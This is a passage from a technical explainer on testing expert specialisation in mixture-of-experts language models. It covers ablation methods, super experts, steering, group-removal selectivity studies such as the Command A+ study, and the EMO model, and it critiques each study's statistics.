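because knowing the source also tells the analyst the domain. Here the total is 0.20 bits, of which 0.12 lies between domains and 0.08 within them. Reporting both numbers tells a reader that the domain matters, but that two sources of code can also differ considerably.

A study of a real model could use code, law, medicine and mathematics, with three sources for each. The legal sources might be statutes, court judgments and questions from a public forum. Each source would supply 300 passages of 500 tokens, with at most one passage per document and as many authors as possible. Labels should be narrow enough that "medicine" doesn't also include hospital accounting.

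All the passages should have the same length and either no template or the same one. Repeating the run with a second template would show how much the result depends on the template. The analyst should leave template tokens out of the counts and, for each layer, report prompt tokens and generated tokens separately.

Analysts should first remove near-duplicate prompts from the evaluation text. Abramovich and colleagues found that all the multilingual prompts in an older benchmark were requests to translate German into English. They instead chose the prompts that were least similar to one another, which made their measurements of generation speed-up much more repeatable. Some of that repeatability may arise because the procedure picks similar sets of prompts each time. The procedure also favours unusual prompts, so an analyst estimating normal variation within a domain should remove the near-duplicates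 and then sample at random.

Even if domain has no effect on routing, domain averages over three sources each will differ somewhat. The baseline is $I(e;d)$ recalculated after randomly reassigning whole sources to domains. Twelve sources can form four groups of three in 15,400 ways, which is enough to tell whether the real grouping scores unusually high. The four sources in the table can form two pairs in only three ways, so even if the real pairing scored highest, that would be weak evidence.

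Finally, the analyst should hold out one source in each domain, because changing the source can change the conclusion, as Salomone and colleagues found for Spanish in Command A+. In law, for example, the analyst selects the "law experts" using two legal sources and reports their lift on the third, then repeats this with each source held out in turn. Do and colleagues used held-out text, choosing experts on MMLU-Pro and testing them on two other exams. But the scores on one of those exams, GPQA Diamond, imply that it has only 19 biology questions, so the gain of 5.3 percentage points for each Qwen3-30B model is one extra correct answer.

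## Removing or re-weighting one expert

Routing counts can't show whether the model needs an expert. To find out, researchers ablate (disable) the expert or change its weight and measure how the model's predictions change. If $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the loss at token position $t$, the importance of expert $e$ at that position is

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_e^{(t)} = \mathcal{L}_t^{(-e)} - \mathcal{L}_t$$

where $\mathcal{L}_t^{(-e)}$ is the loss with the expert disabled. A negative value means that the model predicts the next token better without the expert.

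### Three ways to disable an expert

Zeroing replaces the expert's output with zero and changes nothing else in the layer. Masking removes the expert before the router selects experts, so the expert with the next-highest score takes its place. Rescaling zeroes the expert and then scales up the remaining routing weights so they sum to one.

Suppose a layer uses two of four experts. The softmax gives the experts weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05, and the first three experts' outputs are 4, 2 and 1 in one entry. Some models use the softmax weights as they are, while others normalize the chosen experts' weights to sum to one. The table shows the layer's output in that entry when an analyst disables expert 2.

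| Operation on expert 2 | Output, softmax weights | Output, normalized weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Zeroing | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Masking | 3.19 | 3.4 |
| Rescaling | 4.0 | 4.0 |

With softmax weights, expert 2 contributes 0.4 to the output, and zeroing removes exactly that amount. Masking raises the output because the softmax then covers only three experts and gives expert 1 a weight of 0.75. Masking also slightly changes the weights on tokens that expert 2 never processed. Rescaling raises the output most because it gives expert 1 a weight of 1.

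How experts are removed or re-weighted can matter more than which experts are chosen. In *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026) disabled the same half of each model's experts in several ways and measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of English Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Weights in training | Intact | Zeroing | Masking | Rescaling |
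|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Softmax | 10.89 | 798.58 | 232.77 | 16,072.70 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Softmax | 9.00 | 17.21 | 45.20 | 258,621.64 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Normalized | 8.01 | 11.23 | 10.90 | 11.54 |

Rescaling severely degrades the two models that don't normalize weights during training. *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) reports that the chosen experts' weights in OLMoE normally sum to about 0.4. Raising the sum to one makes the layer's total expert weight about two and a half times what the rest of the model was trained with. Disabling half the experts is a far larger intervention than disabling one, but even a small change of scale could obscure a single expert's effect.

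Zeroing is the best way to measure how much the model depends on an expert's contribution. Masking is better for predicting the effect of deleting the expert, because it also reflects how well the substitute expert performs. Rescaling is hard to interpret in models that don't normalize weights, because it also amplifies the remaining experts.

### Importance for all text or for none

An expert is specialized in the causal sense only if its importance differs between kinds of text. When an analyst zeroes an expert at one position at a time, its average importance in domain $d$ has two factors:

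$$\text{importance}(e,d) = \text{reach}(e,d)\times\text{harm}(e,d)$$

where harm is the average rise in loss on the tokens that the expert processes. An expert can therefore be more important for code simply because it receives more code.

Suppose the four experts in pattern A of the worked example are exact copies, each used with a weight of one. Zeroing expert 1 harms half the code tokens and no prose tokens, which makes the expert look like a code specialist, but masking it harms no tokens because the expert that replaces it produces the same output.

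At the other extreme, a few experts matter for almost everything. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) found one such expert among Mixtral's 256. Removing it raised perplexity from 3.84 to 6.23 (0.48 nats), while random removal gave 3.86. Accuracy fell on all nine tests, but the drop was 11% on yes/no questions and 58% on grade-school mathematics, so someone who ran only those two tests might mistake it for a mathematics expert.

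Super experts play the same role across different kinds of text. They produce extremely large values in the hidden state. Later layers rely on these values to create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention whatever the text is about. Su and colleagues found the same super experts in web text, Chinese exam questions, mathematics and code.

Their results for DeepSeek-R1 also show that the increase in loss can understate how important the removed experts are. Removing ten super experts raised perplexity on WikiText-2 only from 3.33 to 5.18, but lowered average accuracy on five reasoning and coding tests from 76% to 2%.

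### The causal audit

Engmann and colleagues tested whether common statistics predict importance. Their June 2026 workshop paper covers OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with five layers from each. For every routed expert, they calculated four statistics over the whole text:

- how often the router uses the expert;
- the average size of its output;
- its average routing weight when active;
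- the standard deviation of its activations.

The researchers tested four statistics in 15 layers, giving 60 combinations, or cells. For each cell, they sampled 200 token positions from WikiText-2. At each position, they ranked the active experts by the statistic, zeroed the highest-ranked expert and recorded the change in loss, then did the same for the lowest-ranked. If a statistic is useful, zeroing the highest-ranked expert should produce a reliably larger change. They measured the difference between the two changes with Cohen's d, which is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences were normally distributed, a value of 0.23 would mean that the higher-ranked expert mattered more at about 59% of positions.

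No statistic met the researchers' criterion in any cell. The criterion required a t-test p-value below 0.0025, which corrects for testing 20 cells per model, and a consistent result from a Wilcoxon test, which doesn't assume normally distributed differences. Every effect was below 0.23.

As a control, Engmann and colleagues ranked experts by their routing weight on the token itself. This ranking predicted importance only in OLMoE's last layer (Cohen's d = 0.231, p = 0.0013). A compression method couldn't use these weights to choose experts in advance, because they are available only after the model has processed the token up to that layer.

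The null result is not clear-cut, because the researchers held one effect and the control to different standards. The largest of the 60 effects, 0.222 for the standard deviation of activations in Qwen's last layer, passed the corrected t-test with p = 0.002. The researchers rejected it because its Wilcoxon p-value was 0.036, but the control's was 0.019, also above its corrected threshold of 0.01. Under the same rule, both would pass or both would fail. Still, the t-test result is weak evidence of an effect, since 60 independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.0025 by chance about 14% of the time.

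Of the 60 individual effects, 44 are also positive, although the paper describes their signs as inconsistent. Output size has a positive effect in 14 of 15 cells, averaging 0.06, so it may weakly predict importance. With 200 positions, even a true effect of 0.2 would pass the corrected t-test only about 40% of the time. The audit is good evidence against a strong relationship but can't rule out a weak one.

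### How far the audit reaches

The audit compares only experts that are active on the same token, so it tests how much harm removing an expert does there but doesn't account for how many tokens use that expert. An expert that the router never selects has no importance, even if usage predicts harm poorly among active experts. Usage could therefore still help a compression method choose which experts to delete.

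Engmann and colleagues accept that their result doesn't show that such methods fail, but argue that they succeed because the early layers are so redundant that almost any selection works. That can't be true of every model. When Cheng and colleagues zeroed half the experts in Granite-3.1-3B, choosing those with the lowest activation gave a perplexity of 113, while three random choices gave between 11,428 and 93,759. Random choices may sometimes remove super experts, which a ranking by activation would probably keep.

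The audit also couldn't have found DeepSeek-V2-Lite's two super experts, which are in layers 3 and 4, because it tested only layers 1, 7, 13, 20 and 26.

The results also provide little evidence about domain specialization, because the text came from English Wikipedia articles. An expert that matters only for Arabic or Python would seldom be active on these articles, and so would seldom enter the comparison. A better test of domain specialization would sample positions from several domains and compare each expert's importance between them.

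Engmann and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They zero one expert at one position, whereas compression removes experts everywhere and then usually retrains the model. Their confidence intervals are wide, about 0.14 on either side of each effect. All three models use many small experts, so the statistics might work better in a model with fewer, larger ones, such as Mixtral. Three models are also too few to explain why the control succeeded only in OLMoE's last layer.

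### When another expert can do the job

Disabling experts one at a time can miss a function that two of them share. Suppose two experts both write the information that a bracket is open, and a later layer needs it from only one of them to close the bracket. Disabling either expert alone changes nothing, but disabling both prevents the model from closing the bracket.

Engmann and colleagues measured redundancy in OLMoE by zeroing up to seven of the eight active experts, starting with the expert that had the highest routing weight. They did this one layer at a time, at 500 positions per layer. The table gives the rise in loss, in nats, for three of the six layers they tested.

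| | Layer 0 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, one expert removed | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| Mean, seven removed | 0.028 | 0.083 | 0.431 |
| Median, seven removed | 0.000 | 0.012 | below 0.02 |
| 95th percentile, seven removed | 0.433 | 0.709 | 2.633 |

In the five tested layers from 0 to 9, removing seven experts raised mean loss by at most 0.083 nats. Either these layers usually have little effect on next-token prediction at the positions tested, or later layers compensate for the removed experts.

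The mean hides large increases in loss at a few positions. Even in layer 0, loss rose by at least 0.43 nats at one position in 20. An expert with a narrow role would produce this pattern, with no effect on most tokens and a large effect on a few. Researchers looking for specialization should therefore check whether the tokens with the largest increases have something in common.

Athmaram and colleagues tried a more targeted test in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They identified experts that the router tends to choose for words about religion, then removed one of them from one layer while the model completed sentences about religion. Compared with removing another expert whose output was about the same size, this lowered the probability of religious words by 0.09 percentage points. The confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.43 points to a rise of 0.24, so the test found no reliable effect. They suggest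 that the model may compensate for one missing expert.

### Attributing output without intervening

Attribution avoids the problem of compensation because it leaves the model unchanged. Herbst and colleagues used it to check their descriptions of OLMoE's experts. They selected ten random experts from each of three layers and had a language model use each expert's description to write 20 test prompts. Every prompt contains a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target.

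They estimated each expert's direct contribution to the score of target word $w$ as

$$A_{e\to w} = \text{LN}_{\text{lin}}\big(g_e f_e(x)\big)^{\top} u_w$$

where $g_e f_e(x)$ is the expert's weighted output, $u_w$ is the target's output embedding, and $\text{LN}_{\text{lin}}$ is a linear approximation of the model's final normalization step. They then ranked the layer's 64 experts by this contribution.

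In most cases, the tested expert ranked first or in the top eight. Ranking first is informative, but ranking in the top eight is much less so, because only the eight active experts contribute anything and any of them with a positive contribution makes the top eight.

The control is also weaker than it looks. On prompts written for other experts, the router did not select the tested expert in 80% of cases. If the router used all experts equally, that figure would be 87.5%.

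Herbst and colleagues say the results capture the model's causal mechanics, but they did not intervene on the model in this test. Without the expert, another expert might promote "room" just as strongly, or later layers might supply it. Their impact statement recommends checking expert descriptions with ablations. On these prompts, they could zero the tested expert and see whether the target's probability falls more than when they zero another active expert.

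### Domain experts and driver experts

Changing an expert's weight is gentler than removing it. *What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to study "domain experts", which the router prefers for one kind of text, and "driver experts", which strongly influence the output. The paper examines Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE on emotion recognition in television dialogue, MMLU and grade-school mathematics.

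To find domain experts, they calculate an entropy term for expert $i$ in domain $D$ and combine it with the rate $A_i(D)$ at which the router selects the expert:

$$H_i(D) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[-\tilde p_i(x)\ln\tilde p_i(x)\big] \qquad S_i(D) = \big(1-H_i(D)\big)\,A_i(D)$$

Here $\tilde p_i(x)$ is the expert's weight after normalizing over the chosen experts. Hu and colleagues interpret a high $S_i(D)$ as frequent and confident use.

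The entropy term does not measure confidence well, because $-p\ln p$ is small for very low weights as well as very high ones. An expert with a constant weight of 0.01 gets a certainty of 0.95, while one with a weight of 0.9 gets 0.91. Certainty also can't fall below 0.63, so $S_i(D)$ mostly reflects the expert's reach, $A_i(D)$, which can't by itself show a preference for the domain.

To find driver experts, they change an expert's router score by one unit and compare the model's original predictions, $P$, with its new ones, $Q_i$:

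$$\text{CE}(i) = D(P\,\|\,Q_i)$$

This causal effect measures how sensitive the predictions are to routing, not what would happen if the expert were missing. The effect is a divergence, which is never negative, so it also doesn't show whether the change made the predictions better or worse.

Hu and colleagues then multiplied the selected experts' router scores by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8. Accuracy on the emotion task changed as follows.

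| Experts adjusted | Mixtral | DeepSeekMoE | Qwen1.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 60.8% | 61.3% |
| Domain experts, increased | 54.6% | 62.4% | 62.5% |
| Domain experts, decreased | 44.1% | 55.3% | 54.2% |
| Driver experts, increased | 56.9% | 64.4% | 64.3% |
| Driver experts, decreased | 43.1% | 51.5% | 50.3% |

The paper reports average gains across the three tasks of 2.08% for domain experts and 3.00% for driver experts, while its tables give averages of 1.5 and 2.0 percentage points. On mathematics, increasing the domain experts gave the same accuracy as increasing the driver experts in all three models, which may be a copying error, since decreasing them gave different results.

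The consistent direction of the gains is some evidence that these experts matter. But without a comparison with randomly chosen experts, or with the same experts on another task, the gains don't show specialization. Multiplying scores is also an unreliable way to change weights, because multiplying a negative score by 1.2 lowers it. Adding a constant would avoid this.

### Steering towards an expert

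In each of 16 middle layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, Athmaram and colleagues found the expert most often ranked first for Chinese words about religion. They then promoted these experts by adding 8 to their router scores while the model continued neutral English sentences. Because they chose the experts using Chinese words, the effect on English couldn't come from repeating those words. The probability of English religious words was 7.1 times as high as when they promoted random experts, but it was still only 0.8%, and the generated text changed little.

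Part of the effect comes from the expert's unusually large weight. The top expert normally has a weight of about 0.42, and the intervention raised this to about 0.96. When the researchers set the weight to a nominal 0.42, religious words were 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. Randomly chosen experts had no such effect at any weight, so the effect also depends on which experts are chosen.

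The same paper found an effect from promoting these experts but no reliable effect from removing one. The two results are compatible, because an expert can make religious words more likely without being the model's only source of them. The steering test also promoted 16 experts at once, while the removal test disabled one.

Steering also works in a model whose experts are exceptionally simple. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained small models of about 80 million parameters, with 1,024 experts in each of eight layers. Each expert has the form

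$$f_i(x) = u_i\,\text{Swish}(v_i^{\top}x)$$

Expert $i$ reads one direction in the hidden state, $v_i$, and writes in one direction, $u_i$. Comparing $u_i$ with the output embeddings shows which words the expert promotes. By this method, about 15% of experts had a single clear theme, such as European capitals or words for time order.

The router compares each token's position in a 64-dimensional space with a learned centre for each expert. Moving a token towards the centre of an expert for time words raised the probability of such words by a median of 321% across 44 prompts. However, this also changes the scores of the other experts in the layer, so the chosen expert may not be responsible for the whole effect.

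Blocking a single expert is a cleaner test. Blocking one expert lowered the probability of time words by 34%, and blocking a different one lowered the probability of place names by 23%. The effect on numbers and connecting words was close to zero because the router rarely chose the blocked expert on the test prompts.

Blocking random experts had no effect, but that is a weak control. In one version of the model, the router selects 12 of 1,024 experts for each token, so a random expert would be active on only about 1% of tokens. Blocking another expert that was active on the same prompts would show whether the effect was specific to the targeted expert.

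Ternovtsii and Bilak found comparable steering effects with an ordinary linear router, so the results don't depend on the cosine router. But the experts' simplicity may well matter, because an expert in a model such as OLMoE can write in many directions, and promoting it may have several unrelated effects.

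## Removing groups of experts to test selectivity

Disabling one expert may change nothing if another expert shares its function, so researchers also remove whole groups. A group test can measure selectivity, meaning how far an ablation harms one domain while sparing the others. Let $\Delta(F,d)$ be the rise in loss on domain $d$ when group $F$ is missing. If the analyst chose the group for domain $A$, selectivity requires that

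$$\Delta(F,A) > \Delta(\text{random group},A) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\max_{d\neq A}\Delta(F,d)}{\Delta(F,A)} \text{ is small}$$

The first condition excludes damage that removing any group of that size would cause. The second uses the worst damage elsewhere because an average over many domains can obscure severe damage to one of them.

### Why two groups are better than one

Suppose removing group $F$ raises loss by 0.6 nats on code and 0.1 on prose. The group may be specialized in code, but the model may also be more fragile on code, so that any serious damage raises loss there first.

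Removing a second group can rule out that explanation. Suppose removing group $G$ raises loss by 0.5 nats on prose and 0.1 on code. If the groups differed only in how severely their removal damages the model, removing the same group would do more harm on both domains. Instead, removing $F$ does more harm on code and removing $G$ does more harm on prose. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. Testing for it doesn't require comparing a nat on code with a nat on prose, because each comparison is between two groups on the same domain.

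Chen and colleagues found such a pattern in Qwen3-30B-A3B, using grade-school mathematics questions in eight languages. They masked the experts exclusive to one language at a time. In the early layers, masking the Swahili experts cut accuracy in Swahili from 54.8% to 6.8%, while the other seven languages lost 1.6 points on average. Masking the Bengali experts cut Bengali from 84.8% to 53.6%, and the others lost 2.7 points on average. (The paper's caption for these averages is ambiguous, but only this reading fits its baseline accuracies.)

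The paper reports the average loss across the other languages, not the largest, but the averages limit how much masking each group can have hurt the other group's language. Seven losses averaging 1.6 points add up to about 11, so Bengali can't have lost anything like 31 points when the Swahili experts were masked unless other languages improved. The effect also depended on depth. Masking in the middle layers lowered Swahili by 6.8 points and Bengali by only 0.8.

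The way researchers choose groups of experts can make selectivity easier to find. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025), which simulates language disorders by damaging experts, found that some of the experts with the largest effects mattered for both grammar and meaning. It excluded those experts before damaging the grammar and meaning groups. This suits a simulation of a selective disorder, but the results can't show how separable grammar and meaning are in the whole model.

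### DeepSeekMoE and irreplaceable experts

An early group test, in *DeepSeekMoE* (January 2024), measured something different. The paper introduced a design with many small experts and compared it with a larger model built on GShard, an older design with fewer, bigger experts. The DeepSeekMoE model has 63 routed experts and one shared expert, and uses seven routed experts per token. The GShard model has 16 experts and uses two per token. Both models had a loss of 1.808 on the Pile.

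For each token, the researchers masked the fraction of experts with the highest routing probability and let the router choose from the rest. Loss rose faster in DeepSeekMoE, which they interpret as a sign that its experts are less redundant, so the remaining ones are worse at replacing those removed. The replacements may also have had smaller routing weights, which would weaken the layer's output, so part of the difference could come from the routers.

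Even if the paper's interpretation is correct, the test shows that experts are hard to replace, not that they specialize by domain. An expert for commas could be just as hard to replace as an expert for law, and the test doesn't distinguish the two because the masked group changes with every token and the loss is averaged over all kinds of text.

Disabling the shared expert in the paper's model and adding one more routed expert raised loss from 1.808 to 2.414. The shared expert is therefore very hard to replace, but it isn't specialized to any domain, because it processes every token.

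### The Command A+ study

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria designed their June 2026 study of Command A+ to test selectivity directly. They ran labelled text through the model and selected the 16 experts with the highest lift for each of six categories: Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning. They pre-registered these six groups, which they call families, fixing each family's members and expected role before removing any experts.

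They then masked one family at a time in every layer. A family had to pass two tests to count as a module:

- The damage to its own category had to exceed the mean damage from about ten random groups of 16 experts by more than two standard deviations.
- The worst damage to another category of the same kind (another language, or another capability) could be at most one third of the damage to its own.

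The looser version of these rules uses the measured values. The strict version uses the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for damage to the family's own category and the upper end for damage elsewhere.

The table gives the main results in nats per token. The language results come from Wikipedia articles, and the results for the three capabilities appear to come from the loss on reference solutions.

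| Family | Own category | Upper end of random band | Worst other category | Looser rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Pass, by 0.002 | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | Fail | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | Fail, by 0.009 | Fail |
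| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | not given | Fail | Fail |

Removing the Arabic family raised perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49. Removing any family except general reasoning hurt its own category more than removing random groups of experts did, so the failures indicate a lack of selectivity rather than that the experts are unimportant.

### How the verdicts changed

The Spanish family looked selective on FLORES-200, a set of passages translated into many languages, but on Wikipedia text, removing it also harmed Arabic. The paper's discussion attributes this to experts shared by the Spanish and Arabic families, although its results section leaves the cause open. The families share two experts, which is the number expected if two groups of 16 were drawn at random from 128 experts.

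For mathematics, the result depended on the metric. Removing the mathematics family of experts lowered accuracy by 16 points on mathematics problems and by 11 on MMLU-Pro, so it seemed to damage reasoning in general. When measured by the loss on reference solutions, the same family met the looser rule for selectivity. Salomone and colleagues suggest that the loss on a short answer doesn't test the reasoning that the two tasks share.

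Removing the code family of experts did not change accuracy on 60 programming problems, although it greatly increased loss on the text of those problems. The test was too small to show whether the model needs these experts to solve programming problems.

The statistical threshold alone reduces the number of modules from three to one. Even a count of three would be fragile, because Spanish passed and code failed by tiny margins.

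The main experiments used a release of Command A+ with expert weights compressed to four bits, which might have blurred real differences between experts. In a rerun at full precision, Arabic was again the only family to pass the strict rule, with a rise of 1.81 nats against a random band of 0.69. Spanish, which had narrowly passed the looser rule, narrowly failed it in the rerun.

The other check applied the method to Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) had found separate groups of experts for languages and tasks. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, they identified these groups by comparing how often the router used each expert on a language or task with how often it used that expert on general English text. They also found that promoting English task experts in the middle layers improved performance in other languages by 1–2%, while promoting language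 experts made it worse.

Salomone and colleagues recovered the separation between language experts and task experts. In Qwen, the top experts for two languages had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.19 for a language and a task. In Command A+, the figures were 0.49 and 0.40. Because these figures describe routing, they show that the first step of the method can find separate groups, but they don't show that the ablation step can identify a module.

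### How much the study can support

Salomone and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their verdicts cover only one model, and the accuracy tests are small. The mathematics test has only 25 problems, so a 16-point drop is a difference of four problems. They also have no negative control, meaning a case known to have no modules, which would show how often the test finds one by mistake. They could create one by shuffling the category labels before selecting the families and then running the whole procedure.

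The published values also suggest a possible flaw in the expert families that the paper doesn't discuss. The paper identifies the two experts shared by the Spanish and Arabic families as numbers 30 and 86, without naming a layer, which suggests that each family is one list of 16 numbers masked in all 32 layers. Expert numbers are arbitrary, so expert 30 in one layer has no special connection to expert 30 in the next. If the families were built this way, they probably include many experts with no preference for the category, and a test with separate lists for each layer might find more modules.

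The one-third rule also counts damage that removing any group of experts would cause. Suppose removing random groups raises the loss by 0.3 nats on both Chinese and English. The raw increases for the Chinese family, 0.63 nats on Chinese and 0.37 on English, fail the rule. Subtracting the random-group increase leaves 0.33 on Chinese and 0.07 on English, which would satisfy it comfortably.

The rule compares nats per token across languages, so its result also depends on how the tokenizer splits each language. Cohere (2026) reports that the new tokenizer in Command A+ is 20% more efficient for Arabic. If that means 20% fewer tokens, the same total damage spread over the old number of tokens would be 1.44 nats per token instead of 1.80. Arabic would still pass the looser rule, but a family as close to the limit as Spanish could pass or fail because of the tokenizer alone.

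Comparing pairs of families avoids the problem of units. Removing the Spanish family raises the loss on Arabic by 0.43 nats, far less than the 1.80 from removing the Arabic family. Removing the Arabic family raises the loss on any other domain, including Spanish, by at most 0.43, while removing the Spanish family raises the loss on Spanish by 1.29. In both languages, removing the language's own family does more damage than removing the other family. On the measured values, every pair of language families shows this double dissociation, and so do mathematics and code. Most of the families therefore look partly specialized, even though they fail as self-contained modules.

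The neuron-level results would predict partial specialization. In the six models that Zhou and colleagues examined, 13% to 23% of experts contained 66% to 83% of the neurons important only to a given domain. Removing whole experts would therefore miss some of a domain's neurons and remove some that other domains use. Command A+ wasn't among the six models, so this is only a possible explanation.

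### Random groups that carry the same traffic

Another criticism, also analysis rather than a finding of the paper, is that the random groups match each family in number of experts but not in traffic, the share of a domain's assignments that a group receives. A random group of 16 out of 128 experts receives 12.5% of the assignments on average. The Arabic family receives more than that on Arabic text if the router favours it there.

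Suppose the family carries 40% of the assignments on Arabic and 10% on English, and every displaced assignment does the same harm whichever expert it came from. Removing the family then does 3.2 times as much damage to Arabic as removing a random group, and four times as much damage to Arabic as to English, so the family passes both tests. Two such families would show a double dissociation, although neither contains an expert that is unusually useful for its language.

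The existing comparison is appropriate for predicting how deleting the family will affect the model's performance on Arabic. But it doesn't show that the family's experts do something for Arabic that other experts couldn't do equally well given the same traffic.

Matching the traffic of a whole group is difficult. In the example, the other 112 experts each receive about 0.54% of Arabic assignments on average, so a random group would need about 75 of them to receive 40%. Removing that many would leave the router with few substitutes.

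Matching the traffic token by token is easier. Where the router has chosen three experts from the Arabic family, for example, the analyst instead disables three of the other chosen experts, with routing weights as similar as possible. If the family fills more than half of a token's eight places, there aren't enough other experts to match it, so both ablations should skip that token. If removing the family still raises Arabic loss more than the matched removal does, traffic can't explain the difference.

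Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, took a step in this direction with a second kind of control. They asked factual questions in up to 42 languages and looked for experts that the router used more in languages where the model answered correctly. For each question, they then disabled these experts, which averaged about 20 in GLM-4.5-Air and 17 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, out of roughly 6,000 in each model.

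| Experts disabled | Correct answers lost, GLM-4.5-Air | Correct answers lost, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Found for this question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Found for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Random, same number | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The middle row is the stricter control because its experts were selected by the same procedure for a different question, so they should resemble the tested group in most other respects. The low figures suggest that the tested experts aren't simply important for factual questions in general.

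However, the experts found for a question probably still receive more tokens on that question than the swapped ones. The test also used the same languages that were used to select the experts. Selecting experts in half the languages and testing them in the other half would show how much of the effect generalizes across languages.

### Keeping a few experts and discarding the rest

Retention is the converse test. The analyst keeps only the experts chosen for a domain and measures how well the model still performs. This tests whether the group is sufficient, whereas removal tests whether it is necessary. A group can be sufficient but unnecessary if other experts duplicate it, and it can be necessary but insufficient if the model also relies on generalists.

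Wang, Bhagia and Min (May 2026), in *EMO*, trained a model to pass the retention test. The work comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of California, Berkeley. The model has 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, one of them shared, and was designed on the assumption that the tokens of one document usually belong to one domain. During training, each document gets its own pool of experts, chosen by the router's average softmax weights over the document's $T$ tokens:

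$$\mathcal{D} = \text{the } d \text{ experts with the highest values of } \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_i(x_t)$$

Each token can then use only experts in $\mathcal{D}$, and the router's weights within the pool are rescaled to sum to one. If $d$ equals the number of experts used per token, every token in the document gets the same experts. If $d$ equals the number of routed experts, the layer works as an ordinary mixture of experts. Models trained with a fixed $d$ performed worse with pools of other sizes, so the researchers drew a new $d$ at random for each document. They also balanced load over many documents at once, because local balancing would push tokens from the same document toward different experts.

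For comparison, they trained a standard model with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens. They also took a standard model and applied document pools only in a final training phase of 50 billion tokens. For each of 16 subject groups in MMLU, they ranked the experts by average routing probability on sample questions and kept only the highest-ranked ones. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with no further training after the other experts were removed.

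| Experts kept per layer | Standard model | Pools in the final phase only | EMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.4 | 42.3 | 42.8 |
| 64 | 39.4 | 41.3 | 42.5 |
| 32 | 30.8 | 38.8 | 41.4 |
| 16 | 24.6 | 35.4 | 39.9 |
| 8 | 22.7 | 32.1 | 36.1 |

With 16 experts, EMO scores 2.9 points lower than with all of them, which Ai2 describes as close to the full model's performance. But guessing among four options already scores 25%. Counting only points above that, EMO keeps about 84% of its performance with 16 experts, while the standard model keeps none. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems where guessing doesn't help, EMO scored 12.2% with 16 experts and 12.0% with all of them, while the standard model fell from 13.9% to 2.3%.

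As a full model, EMO was slightly worse than the standard one on several tests, including GSM8K, so modularity may have a small cost.

Poor expert selection doesn't explain the standard model's failure. The researchers also tried EASY-EP, a more elaborate selection method from *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025). EASY-EP helped the standard model when many experts remained, but accuracy still fell sharply when few did.

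### What EMO's controls rule out

EMO's accuracy depends on which experts remain. When the subsets were chosen at random, accuracy fell quickly towards chance as they shrank. This is evidence that EMO, which was trained with missing experts, did not simply learn to tolerate missing experts of any kind.

Outperforming random subsets doesn't show that the chosen experts are specific to a subject, because a set of experts that handles exam questions in general would also do better than a random set. The decisive test would be to swap the subsets, for example by answering physics questions with the experts selected for law. If accuracy stayed high, the subsets would share a general ability, and if it fell, they would be specific to their subjects.

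The "other" category in MMLU provides some indirect evidence of selectivity. It mixes miscellaneous subjects, so a small domain subset of experts should perform poorly on it. In versions trained on 130 billion tokens, keeping only 32 experts lowered EMO's score by 12.4 points on this category but by only about one point on average across the rest. A standard model trained from the start with 32 experts scored 50.1% on "other", well above the 39.8% that EMO's subset scored. Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore left the category out of their averages, so those averages measure performance on coherent subjects only.

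The models also differ in their routing statistics. When the researchers grouped tokens by routing, EMO's groups corresponded to subjects such as health and US politics, while the standard model's included prepositions and forms of "to be". Across 24 web domains, the cosine similarity of expert use was above 0.6 for most pairs of domains in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO. Some of this difference follows directly from EMO's training, which forces tokens in the same document to share experts. The retention results are stronger evidence because they measure performance.

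A standard model can do badly at retention even if its experts have domain preferences. If each subject's traffic is spread over many experts, keeping only 32 discards much of it, even when some experts strongly prefer the subject. The model that used document pools only in the final phase closed about three quarters of the gap between the standard model and EMO at 32 experts. Either the standard model already had some usable domain structure or the final phase created it quickly, and we can't tell which from the retention scores.

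EMO could also provide the controls that the Command A+ study lacked. Ai2 has released both EMO and the standard model, which share an architecture and training data but differ greatly in modularity. A researcher could run the same removal test on both, with families chosen separately in each layer and random groups matched for traffic. If the test found no more selective families in EMO than in the standard model, it would be failing to detect modularity that training had produced.
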